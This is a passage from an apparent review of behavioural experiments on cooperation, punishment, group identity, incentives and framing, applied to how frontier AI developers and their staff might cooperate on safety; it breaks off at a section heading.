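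At first, people give much more to shared funds than self-interest would predict. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of 12 experiments in which average contributions began at 40% to 60% of what participants had. In the final round, 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing.

When Andreoni (1988) restarted the game, people began giving again. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) point out in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* that this does not fit the explanation that giving had fallen because people learned that free riding pays.

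Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, looked instead at what people want to do. They asked 44 students in Zurich to fill in a table showing how much they would give for each average contribution by the other three members of their group, from 0 to 20 tokens. One randomly chosen member of each group then had to contribute the amount in their table, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. The students knew they would play only once, which ruled out giving to build a reputation.

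Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who contribute if others contribute and stop when others stop. About 30% entered zero in every row of the table. Another 14% roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, but gave less and less as the others gave more than that. Even the conditional cooperators tended to favour themselves, as only 12% of the entries in their tables were higher than the others' average contribution.

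Fischbacher and Gächter later found similar shares among 140 students, of whom 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders. Herrmann and Thöni (2009) repeated the exercise in Russia and found a comparable share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of other types, according to FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, a page in a catalogue of replications.

These types can explain the decline. Suppose one player in a group of four never gives, and the other three each match the average of what the rest of the group gave in the previous round. If the three begin with 10 tokens each, they give 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third and less than 1 by the seventh. Contributions can also fall without a free rider. If all four players begin with 10 tokens and then each give 80% of the others' previous average, they give 1.3 each by the tenth round.

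Fischbacher and Gächter tested which of these mechanisms mattered more. They had each student play ten rounds in changing groups, either before or after filling in the table, and guess each round what the others would give. Contributions fell in all six sessions, the guesses fell with them, and people nearly always gave less on average than they expected from others. Simulations based on these data showed that contributions would decline even without outright free riders, because most people only partly match what others give.

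A shared safety effort could therefore decline if each developer did slightly less than it believed the others were doing, even if none set out to exploit the effort.

### Punishing free riders

A conditional cooperator in these games can respond to a free rider only by giving less, which also hurts everyone who is still giving. Fehr and Gächter added a way to punish individuals. After each round, players saw what each group member had given and could assign punishment points to one another. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings from that round. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

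The 112 students, again in groups of four with 20 tokens each, played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group, while others changed groups every round. Their average contributions were as follows:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
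| Same group, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the groups that stayed together, 82.5% of the students gave everything they had in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same students gave nothing in the last round without it. Whether the students played with or without punishment first made little difference. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended.

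A small penalty is enough to make free riding unprofitable. If all four players give 20 tokens, each ends the round with 32. A player who gives nothing while the others give 20 each ends with 44. But if each of the others assigns that player one punishment point, at a cost of 1 token each, the free rider ends with 30.8.

It is surprising that anyone pays to punish, because punishment is itself a shared good and a self-interested player would leave it to others, like the new kind of free rider in Han and colleagues' model of safety promises. Yet people punished even in changing groups, where they had almost no chance of meeting the same three people again and could not have recognised them if they did. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free riders. The further someone's contribution fell below the average of the others, the more punishment points that person received.

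Higher contributions do not necessarily leave a group better off, because each punishment costs both sides money. Punishment also depends on accurate information about who gave what. For developers, the closest equivalent to punishment points would be refusing to share research with a rival that publishes none, or criticising it in public. Fines differ because an outside authority imposes them, and they sometimes backfire.

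### A target the group must reach

Averting some dangers takes a minimum total effort, and anything less is wasted. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a game that Milinski and colleagues designed to study this problem in climate change. Six people received €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%.

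A player who pays an equal share contributes €20 and keeps €20 if the group reaches the target. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €36 at the lowest risk, €20 at the middle one and €4 at the highest, which is 90%. The highest risk is therefore the only one that gives the group a clear financial reason to reach the target, and even at that risk only about half the groups did.

Higher risk raised contributions. But according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups narrowly missed the target, which is the worst way to fail because members have already paid and may still lose the rest of their money. As in the assurance game, a little doubt among all the members can be enough to make the group fail.

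In the AI race, by contrast, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect. The two games differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but in the climate game the players all faced the loss together, could easily work out an equal share, and had no prize for being ahead.

In another game about collective risk, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when players could share how they felt and what they expected to happen, even when the groups were culturally mixed. Free riders did not change their behaviour, but players who were already willing to contribute became more likely to continue after their group had fallen behind. The paper suggests that climate negotiators may achieve more by building on existing goodwill than by trying to persuade sceptics. If the same is true of AI, meetings between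 developers would be most useful where several already want to cooperate but doubt one another.

### From volunteers to companies

The stakes in these experiments were small. Winning the AI race brought a prize of £2, and students in the shared-fund experiments went home with about $20 to $35, while frontier developers compete for billions. It may matter even more whose money is at stake. The students could give tokens away without answering to anyone, but a chief executive who pays for safety research that rivals can use is spending investors' money and can be replaced by a board that disapproves. Therefore, finding that half of a student sample are conditional cooperators does not mean that half of all companies will behave that way. The finding is a better guide to people who act for themselves, such as an employee deciding whether to spend a weekend writing up an accident so that other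 companies can learn from it.

A board also decides through discussion, while the volunteers chose alone. These experiments do not show whether discussion would make a board more or less generous than its members would be individually.

Developers also deal with one another repeatedly and by name, which should make cooperation easier than it was in the laboratory. Fehr and Gächter prevented players from building individual reputations and told them which round would be the last, to test whether people would punish without a selfish reason. Even under those conditions, when punishment was not possible, students who stayed in the same group gave about twice as much as those who changed groups. Their contributions still declined, falling to 3.2 tokens out of 20 by the last round.

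In other ways, cooperating was easier in the laboratory than it is for AI developers. The players all started with the same amount of money, knew exactly what each contribution was worth and received accurate figures after every round, whereas a developer usually has to guess how careful its rivals are.

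## Experiments on group identity

The volunteers in the AI race experiment played for imaginary companies they owed no loyalty to, and the students in the shared-fund games did not know who else was in their group. A researcher at a frontier developer may work with the same colleagues for years and come to think of the company's successes as her own. Group identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group. It could make staff more willing to make sacrifices for others, but it also affects which people they consider.

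### Minimal groups

In the early 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues tried to find out how little it takes for people to favour their own group. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes how they asked 14- and 15-year-olds to guess the number of dots on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The researchers then told each teenager privately which group they were in, supposedly based on these answers but actually at random. None of the teenagers knew who else was in their group.

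The participants next divided money between pairs of other people, identified only by code number and group. Suppose one option gives 7 points to a member of the participant's own group and 1 to a member of the other group, a second gives 13 to each, and a third gives 19 and 25. The third is best for both recipients, but only the first puts the participant's own group ahead. Participants gained nothing themselves, yet they consistently favoured their own group. Tajfel and Turner (1979) report in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* that participants cared more about a wide margin over the other group than about the largest possible sum for their own. Fairness also influenced their choices, so many divisions were less lopsided than 7 to 1.

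Gerard and Hoyt (1974) objected that the talk of groups may have hinted to participants that they should discriminate. Tajfel and Turner replied that only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis, and that even these participants did not always act on it. The objection also does not explain why participants would take talk of groups as a hint to compete rather than share. Billig and Tajfel (1973) found the same favouritism when they told participants openly that the groups were random.

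The basic effect, favouritism towards one's own group, has held up well over five decades. Most earlier participants were white, middle-class university students, but Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found the effect in all 20 countries it covered, although its size varied. Favouritism grew when researchers made the groups more prominent or primed people with loyalty and competitiveness, and it shrank when they emphasised equality.

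Tajfel and Turner's explanation became known as social identity theory. People want to think well of themselves, and part of their self-image comes from their groups, which they judge by comparing them with others. They therefore want their own group to come out ahead of the groups that seem relevant for comparison, which are often similar ones. In an experiment by Turner, 144 male students discussed an issue in groups of three and then rated their own group's work and another group's. Some had been told that arts students were definitely better than science students at such tasks. These students favoured their own group more when the other group studied the same kind of subject. Among the others, similarity did not increase the bias.

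Turner used the term "social competition" for rivalry between groups that is not over money or other resources. The theory suggests there would be a good deal of it among frontier developers, because they hire similar people and compare their models on the same tests. An agreement that removed the commercial gain from racing would leave this motive in place.

### When belonging raises giving

Tajfel's participants were dividing the experimenters' money, not their own. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014), a meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, pooled studies in which people had to give something up to help someone else. Participants cooperated more with members of their own group than with outsiders, and the effect was small to medium.

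Group membership shifts average cooperation but predicts little about any one person. By convention, a small effect is 0.2 of a standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ, and a medium effect is 0.5. A randomly chosen person dealing with a fellow member would be more cooperative than a randomly chosen person dealing with an outsider about 56% of the time if the effect is small and 64% if it is medium, compared with 50% if groups made no difference.

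The meta-analysis attributes the gap to people favouring insiders rather than wanting to harm outsiders. The gap was also larger when both players knew they belonged to the same group than when only one knew. A shared identity therefore seems more useful when people can see it in each other than when they hold it privately.

Real groups have a history that minimal groups lack. Goette, Huffman and Meier studied platoons in the Swiss army, which assigns trainee officers to them at random, so differences in behaviour must come from the platoon rather than from friends choosing to serve together. The trainees cooperated more with members of their own platoon. Third parties who could punish a defector did so most heavily when the victim was from their own platoon. But punishers were not indiscriminately harsher toward outsiders.

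Researchers still disagree about why people favour their own group. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* points out that people may care more about members of their group or may expect better behaviour from them. The second explanation would be more encouraging for rival developers, because conditional cooperators might then cooperate with a rival they could see was reliably careful, even if they felt no bond with it.

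Kramer and Brewer (1984) had 172 undergraduates draw on a shared resource that could run out. As it ran low, they took less if they thought of the group as residents of one community than if they thought of it as a mixture of young and elderly people. The form of the decision matters too. Brewer and Kramer (1986) had 88 undergraduates either contribute to a common pool or take from it, in two versions of a task with identical outcomes. The researchers also varied the size of the group and whether students saw themselves as individuals or as part of a collective.

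In the 1986 experiment, people kept more for themselves when the task was to contribute to a shared pool than when it was to take from one. In the contribution version, they also kept more in large groups than in small ones. When the pool ran low in a large group, a collective identity had opposite effects in the two versions. Publishing safety research is a kind of contributing, while pacing is closer to taking less, so the result is a reason to doubt that one appeal to common interest would work equally well for both.

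### Talking, belonging and promising

Over about ten years, Robyn Dawes, John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and their colleagues tested whether people would give money away when they could get nothing in return. Caporael et al. describe the method in *Selfishness examined*. Strangers each received a promissory note, usually for $4 to $6, and decided once and in secret whether to keep the money or give it to the group. The experimenters then paid them one at a time and kept them apart so that they could not reward or threaten each other. More than 1,000 people took part.

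In one of these experiments (1988), some groups discussed the decision first and others stayed silent. Participants initially believed that their gifts would benefit either their own group or another group in the same experiment. Just before they decided, the experimenter told some of them that the money would go to the opposite group. *The Threshold-of-the-Room Effect* gives figures that match this experiment:

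| Expected beneficiary | Actual beneficiary | Gave without discussion | Gave after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | Own group | 37% | 79% |
| Own group | Other group | 30% | 59% |
| Other group | Own group | 45% | 32% |
| Other group | Other group | 20% | 30% |

Discussion roughly doubled giving when people believed, while talking, that their own group would benefit, but it had no consistent effect when they talked about helping the other group. This fits the conclusion of *Social dilemmas* (Dawes and Messick, 2000) that social identity makes people cooperate, but generally only to benefit their own group.

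The second row is harder to explain by identity alone. These participants had just learned that strangers would get the money, and 59% still gave it. Meleady, Hopthrow and Crisp (2013), in *The Group Discussion Effect*, see this as evidence that discussion also produces commitments, which people honour even when somebody else benefits. The drop from 79% to 59% suggests that the beneficiary mattered too.

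Other experiments that Meleady and colleagues review support the same conclusion. In a study by Dawes and colleagues (1977), 27% of people cooperated without talking and 35% after talking about something irrelevant, but 74% cooperated after discussing the dilemma. Bouas and Komorita (1996) found that both kinds of discussion raised people's identification with their group equally, but people cooperated more after discussing the dilemma.

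Kerr and colleagues (1997) tested whether people keep such promises only because others are watching. They said they would videotape the discussions, but then showed some groups a ruined cassette and assured them that nobody would learn what each person had chosen. These groups cooperated as much as groups whose members expected the others to see their choices.

Minimal categories can produce some solidarity on their own, but *Encouraging cooperation* found this effect relatively weak in its experiments. Meleady and colleagues give identity a supporting role, in which feeling part of a group makes people more willing to commit to what it agrees. If they are right, a meeting where developers discuss one particular safety good and say what each will do should do more for cooperation than a friendly dinner for their researchers. However, people in the experiments had to keep their promises only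 until the end of the session.

Hopthrow and Abrams (2010) found that discussion can lead even groups made up entirely of initial defectors to cooperate. When the advantages of mutual cooperation were easy to demonstrate, these groups became as likely to decide to cooperate as groups of initial cooperators. But the people in the discussion were also the people who would benefit from cooperating, whereas a company's board meets without its rivals or the public. In the 1988 experiment, groups that talked among themselves about helping outsiders did not become reliably more generous to them.

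### Loyalty in a contest between groups

Suppose two companies have three teams each, and every team starts with 20 units. A team can spend 10 of them on rushing out a model. This gives 5 units to each team in its own company, including itself, and takes 5 from each team in the rival company. The table shows what each team ends with, first in company A and then in company B.

| | B's teams hold back | B's teams rush |
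|---|---|---|
| A's teams hold back | 20, 20 | 5, 25 |
| A's teams rush | 25, 5 | 10, 10 |

A team that rushes spends 10 units and gets 5 back, so a selfish team would not rush. But its company as a whole gets 15 units for the 10 spent, so a loyal team would. If all six teams are loyal, each ends with 10 units instead of 20.

This is an example of the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, a game that the psychologist Gary Bornstein studied for many years. Under the payoffs Goren and Bornstein describe, members of each group face a prisoner's dilemma among themselves, and the two groups face another with each other. Solving the dilemma within the groups worsens the one between them. If a company's employees work through the weekend to beat a rival's release date, a colleague who goes home at five is free riding, but may be doing the least harm to people outside the company.

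In the original game, a contribution always helps the player's own group and hurts the other, so it is unclear which effect the player wanted. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) separated these motives by adding a second fund that helped the player's own group without affecting the other group. Players gave almost exclusively to this second fund. Talking within the group beforehand increased what they gave to it, but did not make them more aggressive toward the other group.

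This result is more reassuring than Tajfel's finding that people would sacrifice gains for their own group to stay ahead of another, perhaps because Tajfel's participants were spending other people's money, while those in the newer game had to spend their own to hurt a rival. The meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu also supports the more reassuring view.

AI developers do not always have an equivalent of the harmless fund, which lets people help their own group without hurting another. A security engineer who guards her company's model weights out of loyalty also protects the public. But a loyal engineer who gets a model out a month early helps the company partly by taking customers from a rival, and may push that rival to cut its own tests short. He may therefore contribute to a race even if he bears the rival no ill will.

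Loyalty to a nation raises the same problem on a larger scale. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) found that people were more motivated to trust and help their own group than to harm others. People cooperated more with both insiders and outsiders when their own reputation was at stake.

Romano and colleagues later extended this work to 18,411 people in 42 nations (2021). Each played a prisoner's dilemma with someone from the same nation, someone from another nation or a person of unknown nationality. People cooperated more with their compatriots, and the gap was similar across the nations studied and in both private and public decisions. Reputation may therefore raise cooperation with foreigners without closing this gap. But the players had no advisers, intelligence reports or voters to consider, as a government negotiating over AI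 does.

### A common identity

A common identity, such as a profession or humanity, includes two or more rival groups. The hope is that people who adopt it will treat former outsiders as members of their own group. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, this would lower the enmity between teams, which usually lowers the risk.

The best-known evidence that rivals can reconcile comes from a summer camp. In 1954, Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma and kept them in two separate groups for about a week. The researchers then had the groups compete in a tournament for prizes. The boys traded insults, burned flags and raided each other's cabins. Shared meals and films did little to ease the hostility. Relations improved after the researchers staged a series of problems that neither group could easily solve alone, such as a failure in the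 water supply and a truck that would not start.

The study shows that a conflict of this kind can be reversed, but it is weak evidence about how such conflicts arise. Tajfel and Turner note that the camp authorities arranged a contest that one side had to lose. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist Gina Perry used Sherif's archives to argue that the staff did a good deal to stir up hostility. She also described a camp that Sherif abandoned the previous year, where the boys would not turn on one another as planned. The study's evidence of reconciliation comes from the last days of a three-week camp.

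A shared danger from AI resembles the problems staged at Robbers Cave in some ways, since no developer can remove it alone. But the boys there could all see that the water had stopped, and they agreed that they wanted it back. Developers disagree about how large the danger is, and a leading developer may believe that the safest course is for it to win the race.

Gaertner and Dovidio proposed a more general account, the common ingroup identity model. In an experiment with Mann and Murrell (1989), they brought together pairs of three-student groups and encouraged some pairs to think of themselves as one group of six. These students showed less bias than those who still saw two groups, mainly because they had come to like the former outsiders more. In this model, people still favour their own group, and the enlarged group still has outsiders. American developers who came to see themselves as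 one community might cooperate better with one another but no better with Chinese developers.

Buchan and colleagues (2009 and 2011) studied whether people in Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States act on their identity as part of humanity, the one identity that includes everyone. Each person divided ten tokens among a private account, a local fund and a world fund. The researchers doubled contributions to the local fund and shared them among 4 people from the same area. They tripled contributions to the world fund and shared them among 12 people from three countries. A token was therefore worth 1 to its owner if kept, 0.5 if given to the local fund and 0.25 if given to the world fund, although the world fund created the most value overall.

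People who identified more strongly with the world as a whole gave more to the world fund, even after Buchan and colleagues accounted for how much they expected others to give. This is useful evidence that a global identity can accompany costly giving. But the researchers measured identity with survey questions and did not create it, so something else, such as upbringing, might have produced both the identity and the giving. A campaign that persuaded more people to call themselves world citizens might therefore not make them more generous.

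Trying to replace people's existing loyalties can also backfire. In Hornsey and Hogg's (2000) study of humanities students and maths and science students at an Australian university, those encouraged to think of themselves only as members of the university showed more bias between the two fields than those who kept both identities in mind. Drawing on social identity theory, Hornsey and Hogg argue that people value what makes their group distinctive and defend it when a larger group threatens to absorb them. In later work, Gaertner and Dovidio also allow for a dual identity, in which people keep the old group within the new one. Most of the experiments showing the benefits and the backlash were short, so they are weak evidence about an identity that has to last through years of commercial rivalry.

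### Researchers with two loyalties

Staff at frontier developers may have a dual identity, because they belong both to a company and to a research profession that spans companies. No experiments appear to have tested how strongly they identify with either, or what happens when the two conflict, so applying these findings to them is an inference. AI employees signed a letter in July 2026, but it is unclear from the letter whether they did so because of their profession, their politics or their own judgement of the risk.

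Hornsey and Hogg's result suggests that a professional body would do better to ask employees to be good researchers within their companies than to ask them to stop identifying with those companies. Sharing accounts of near misses would suit this approach, because an engineer can share them as a professional without wanting her employer to lose. Agreeing to delay a release is harder, because such an agreement is largely meant to make the company accept a loss.

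A researcher's loyalty to her profession may not conflict with her loyalty to her company. If she believes that her company is the most careful one, she may conclude that a responsible scientist should help it stay ahead. In that case, strengthening her professional identity alone would not make her more willing to slow down. She would also need enough information to judge rivals' precautions fairly, and perhaps enough contact with their researchers to doubt that they are less careful.

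Identity also matters more for contributions that are hard to enforce. Van Vugt and De Cremer (1999) found that people who identified weakly with their group cooperated less than strong identifiers when there was no penalty for defecting, but just as much under the threat of punishment. A company can discipline staff who do not file incident reports, but it is much harder to make an engineer explain carefully what went wrong.

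## Experiments on incentives and intrinsic motivation

Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, argues that AI safety needs developers who want to build beneficial systems, as well as rules and rewards. He calls rules and rewards extrinsic measures because they push AI researchers towards beneficial designs whether or not the researchers care about social benefit. Intrinsic measures try to make researchers want to build beneficial designs. Baum considers intrinsic measures at least as important as extrinsic ones, partly because whether a rule works can depend on people's motives. For example, dog owners generally obey laws on cleaning up after their dogs, although the authorities rarely enforce them, whereas a ban on flag burning might lead more people to burn flags in protest.

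Baum suggests cultivating social norms that favour beneficial AI, choosing messengers whom researchers respect, framing the message attractively and stigmatising harmful designs. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists some of his more specific ideas. Car manufacturers want safe AI, so researchers who want their funding have a reason to build it. Advocates can tell researchers that focusing on safety does not threaten their jobs. They can also ask researchers to say publicly that they care about safety, then remind them of this when they fall short.

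Little research existed on how to promote beneficial AI, so Baum relied mostly on analogies with other fields, such as environmental protection. The idea about public statements has some experimental support. Dickerson and colleagues (1992) found that swimmers took shorter showers if they had signed an appeal to save water and answered questions about their own wasteful habits. Baum also argues by analogy for his ideas about messengers, framing and stigma. For norms, he cites a debate within AI, where the researcher Stuart Russell had urged the field to stop building intelligence for its own sake, but Russell's appeal is not evidence that a new norm would change what people build. Baum (2018) argues in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* that such a norm could last, as norms against slavery and racism have.

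### Fines for late parents

Economists have much more thoroughly studied the claim that rules and payments can backfire. In 1970, Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors would weaken, or "crowd out", their sense of civic duty. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports that Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow assumed instead that a payment simply adds to a donor's altruistic reasons for giving.

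Suppose that 60 of a company's 100 engineers would write up a near miss without any reward. If a $20 bonus persuades 10 of the others and changes nobody else's mind, the company gets 70 write-ups. If it also makes 25 of the 60 see the task as badly paid extra work and stop, the company gets only 45. If only 5 of the 60 stopped, the company would get 65, so an incentive can crowd out some motivation and still increase the number of write-ups.

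Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. They dropped it at the start of the 17th week. The average number of late pickups per centre each week was as follows:

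| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Most parents still came on time, but late pickups in the first group rose from roughly one in 20 to one in ten.

A draft by Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) included a seventh centre with a fine, where late pickups barely changed. The published article omits it and reports that two of the original twelve centres had incomplete records, although the draft had excluded only one for this reason. With the seventh centre included, the average number of late pickups still rises from 7.8 to 14.9, so the main result does not depend on the omission.

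It is less clear that the fine crowded out anyone's motivation. Parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. But their contract said nothing about lateness, so they may also have feared a harsher penalty, such as losing their child's place, and concluded from the small fine that they would not face one. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation. The second more easily explains why parents kept coming late after the fine ended, because they had no reason to start fearing a harsher penalty again.

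Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. In a related experiment, they gave students a 50-question IQ test. Those offered a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra, but those offered 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer did better than both.

### Payments for nuclear waste

In 1993, Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository there. They then asked the same people whether they would accept it if the government paid every resident each year. Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013) reports that 50% said yes without payment and 25% said yes with a payment worth about six weeks' average salary. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee raised the offer, only one person who had refused the first payment changed their mind.

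The payments in this survey were much larger than the Haifa fine, so crowding out may not be limited to trivial sums. However, the question was hypothetical, and residents who had just agreed out of civic duty might have refused the money to avoid seeming to have agreed for it. Making only the paid offer to a separate group would have been a better test.

Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger (1996), in *The old lady visits your backyard*, attributed the fall to people rejecting bribes and losing public spirit, but thought that a longer process of offering compensation might eventually win support. Later evidence is more favourable to payment. In a randomised choice experiment by Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, people supported nuclear power less when it meant a waste repository nearby, and economic incentives reduced this free riding. In a Swiss survey, gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository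 for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 71% accepted a reward for the host region as long as it was not excessive, though most of them would not have to live near the site.

### The dispute over rewards

Psychologists usually study crowding out by paying people to do something enjoyable and then seeing whether they continue when the payment stops. In an early experiment, Deci (1971) paid students to solve puzzles in one session and not in the next. During a break in the unpaid session, they spent less time on the puzzles than they had before he paid them. The experiment had only 24 students, but many similar ones followed.

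Cameron and Pierce (1994) combined 96 experiments and concluded that rewards do not generally reduce intrinsic motivation, but Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 and concluded that they often do. In the 1999 analysis, rewards for taking part in a task, finishing it or performing well reduced the free time people later spent on it by 0.40, 0.36 and 0.28 standard deviations respectively, which are small to medium effects. Praise increased that time by 0.33 standard deviations.

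Part of the disagreement was about boring tasks. Deci and colleagues objected that Cameron and Pierce had mixed them with interesting ones, even though a reward cannot reduce interest that people never had. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) then separated the two and found that rewards increased later activity on boring tasks. On interesting tasks, they found harm from expected payments that depended little on performance. Both sides agreed that praise helps and that paying people merely to do something they enjoy can hurt, but they still disagreed about pay for good work.

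These experiments were mostly short, and they measured what people did after the reward ended, whereas a salaried researcher's pay continues. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) combined studies of performance at work, school and other activities, and found that intrinsic motivation predicted quality better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted quantity. Most of this evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a bonus for each incident report might produce many reports with little in them.

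### Incentives and rules that help

Incentives have often worked even for blood donation, where the dispute began. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim reviewed field studies in 2013 and found that 18 of 19 rewards, such as gift cards, increased donations. However, some of the extra donors at American blood drives would otherwise have gone to another drive nearby.

A small charge can also work. In 2002, Ireland introduced a 15-cent levy on plastic shopping bags, and their use fell by more than 90%. The government had publicised the levy's environmental purpose beforehand. Shoppers could also avoid it easily by bringing a bag, while a parent stuck at work cannot always get to a day-care centre on time.

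Fines for late parents did work in one French city, where lateness had fallen a year after they began. The city had involved parents in planning the scheme and stressed the burden on staff rather than the cost. The fines rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Parents therefore had less reason to think they were buying extra care, or that a fine was the worst that could happen. Because the city introduced all these features together, nobody can tell which mattered most.

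Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) isolated the effect of letting players choose a rule. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma and then voted on whether to penalise one-sided defection, which would turn the dilemma into an assurance game. A computer sometimes ignored the votes and decided at random. The same rule increased cooperation more when the players had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it, even among players who had voted the same way. This is good evidence that the origin of a rule can matter as well as its content, but less direct evidence about fairness, since the experiment did not vary how fair the rule was.

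In *Laws and Norms*, Bénabou and Tirole (2025) offer a theoretical reason why penalties can have opposite effects: people learn about their society from its laws. If they take a harsh penalty as a sign that few others contribute willingly, a softer law may work better, especially for conditional cooperators. If they instead learn from the penalty how much harm the behaviour does, a tougher law may work better.

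Crowding out is therefore most likely when people already do something willingly and a small payment or fine makes it seem like a transaction, or suggests that the authorities distrust them. Incentives are more likely to work when few people would act without them, when the stakes are large enough, or when people accept the purpose of the rule and helped make it. This is a reason to be cautious about paying engineers for each near miss they report, but not a reason to avoid heavy penalties for a company that conceals the theft of a dangerous model. Askell and colleagues also suggest rewarding responsible developers with early access to the newest computing power, which could be very valuable to them.

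### What AI researchers value and fear

Crowding out matters for AI safety only if researchers have some intrinsic motivation to lose. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Of these, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought that the risks were greater. Asked for their single biggest worry, 11% named malicious use, 10% other misuse, 9% misinformation, 7% the effect on jobs, 4% alignment and control, and 3% existential risk.

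O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention AI safety gives to long-term, speculative risks. But the question reveals only each person's greatest worry, so someone who answered "malicious use" might also consider human extinction a serious possibility. The response rate was 7.6%, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so the results may not reflect the views of frontier developers' staff. Many respondents may also have changed their minds since 2024.

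Other recent surveys suggest that concern about risk is common. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence prioritized an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence. In a survey of 2,352 scientists by Bao and colleagues (2025), 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, twice as many as saw mainly benefits. The Pew Research Center found that AI experts, like the public, wanted more regulation. Respondents to these surveys did not have to give up pay, status or an interesting project to answer as they did.

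Baum recommends starting with near-term harms because more researchers already care about them, and he expects some of these researchers to become interested in long-term risks later. The 2024 survey supports starting with near-term harms, but Baum's expectation about long-term risks is more doubtful, because an engineer who worries about fraud may gladly help write a common test for misuse but see no reason to delay a more capable model.

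### Employees and their companies

Even a strongly motivated researcher does not control what her company does. She may recommend another month of testing, but an executive may decide that the delay would cost too much. Her pay may also discourage her from recommending a delay, since many AI employees own shares that rise in value when their company does well.

She can leave, but the company then loses someone who was arguing for caution. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of an OpenAI safety team in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, so a rival now benefited from his motivation. Such moves can reward the more careful employer but also leave the less careful one with fewer internal critics. Going into government is harder because, as Baum (2016) pointed out, the high salaries at AI companies tend to deter experts from doing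 so.

Employee protest has sometimes worked. In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. But staff can also oppose the people meant to restrain a company. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the board left. The board had not cited safety as its reason for dismissing him, but its formal duty was to the company's mission, not to its investors.

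Companies are also less likely than parents to feel guilty about paying a fine. If skipping a test would earn a company $50 million, a $100 million fine with a one-in-five chance of detection would cost it only $20 million on average. A purely profit-seeking company would skip the test. Raising the fine above $250 million would change its decision without crowding out any sense of duty.

The employees may still feel such a duty, and a rule imposed on their company can support it. If the law requires every developer to run the test, a researcher who already wanted to run it no longer has to persuade her managers to accept a delay that rivals would avoid.

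## Experiments on framing and leaders' cues

Unlike a fine or a bonus, a new name for a game doesn't change what a player can gain by cooperating, so a player who cared only about payoffs would ignore it. To test this, Liberman, Samuels and Ross had American college students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *The Name of the Game* (2004), introducing it to some as the Wall Street Game and to others as the Community Game. In the first round, about a third of the students cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two-thirds in the Community Game.

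The researchers had also asked people who knew the students to pick out likely cooperators and likely defectors. These reputations did not predict who cooperated. A second experiment, in which flight instructors made predictions about Israeli pilots, gave similar results. Both groups of predictors also expected the name to matter much less than it did. The experiments were small, with a few dozen players in each, but the name made a large difference.

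### Why a name matters

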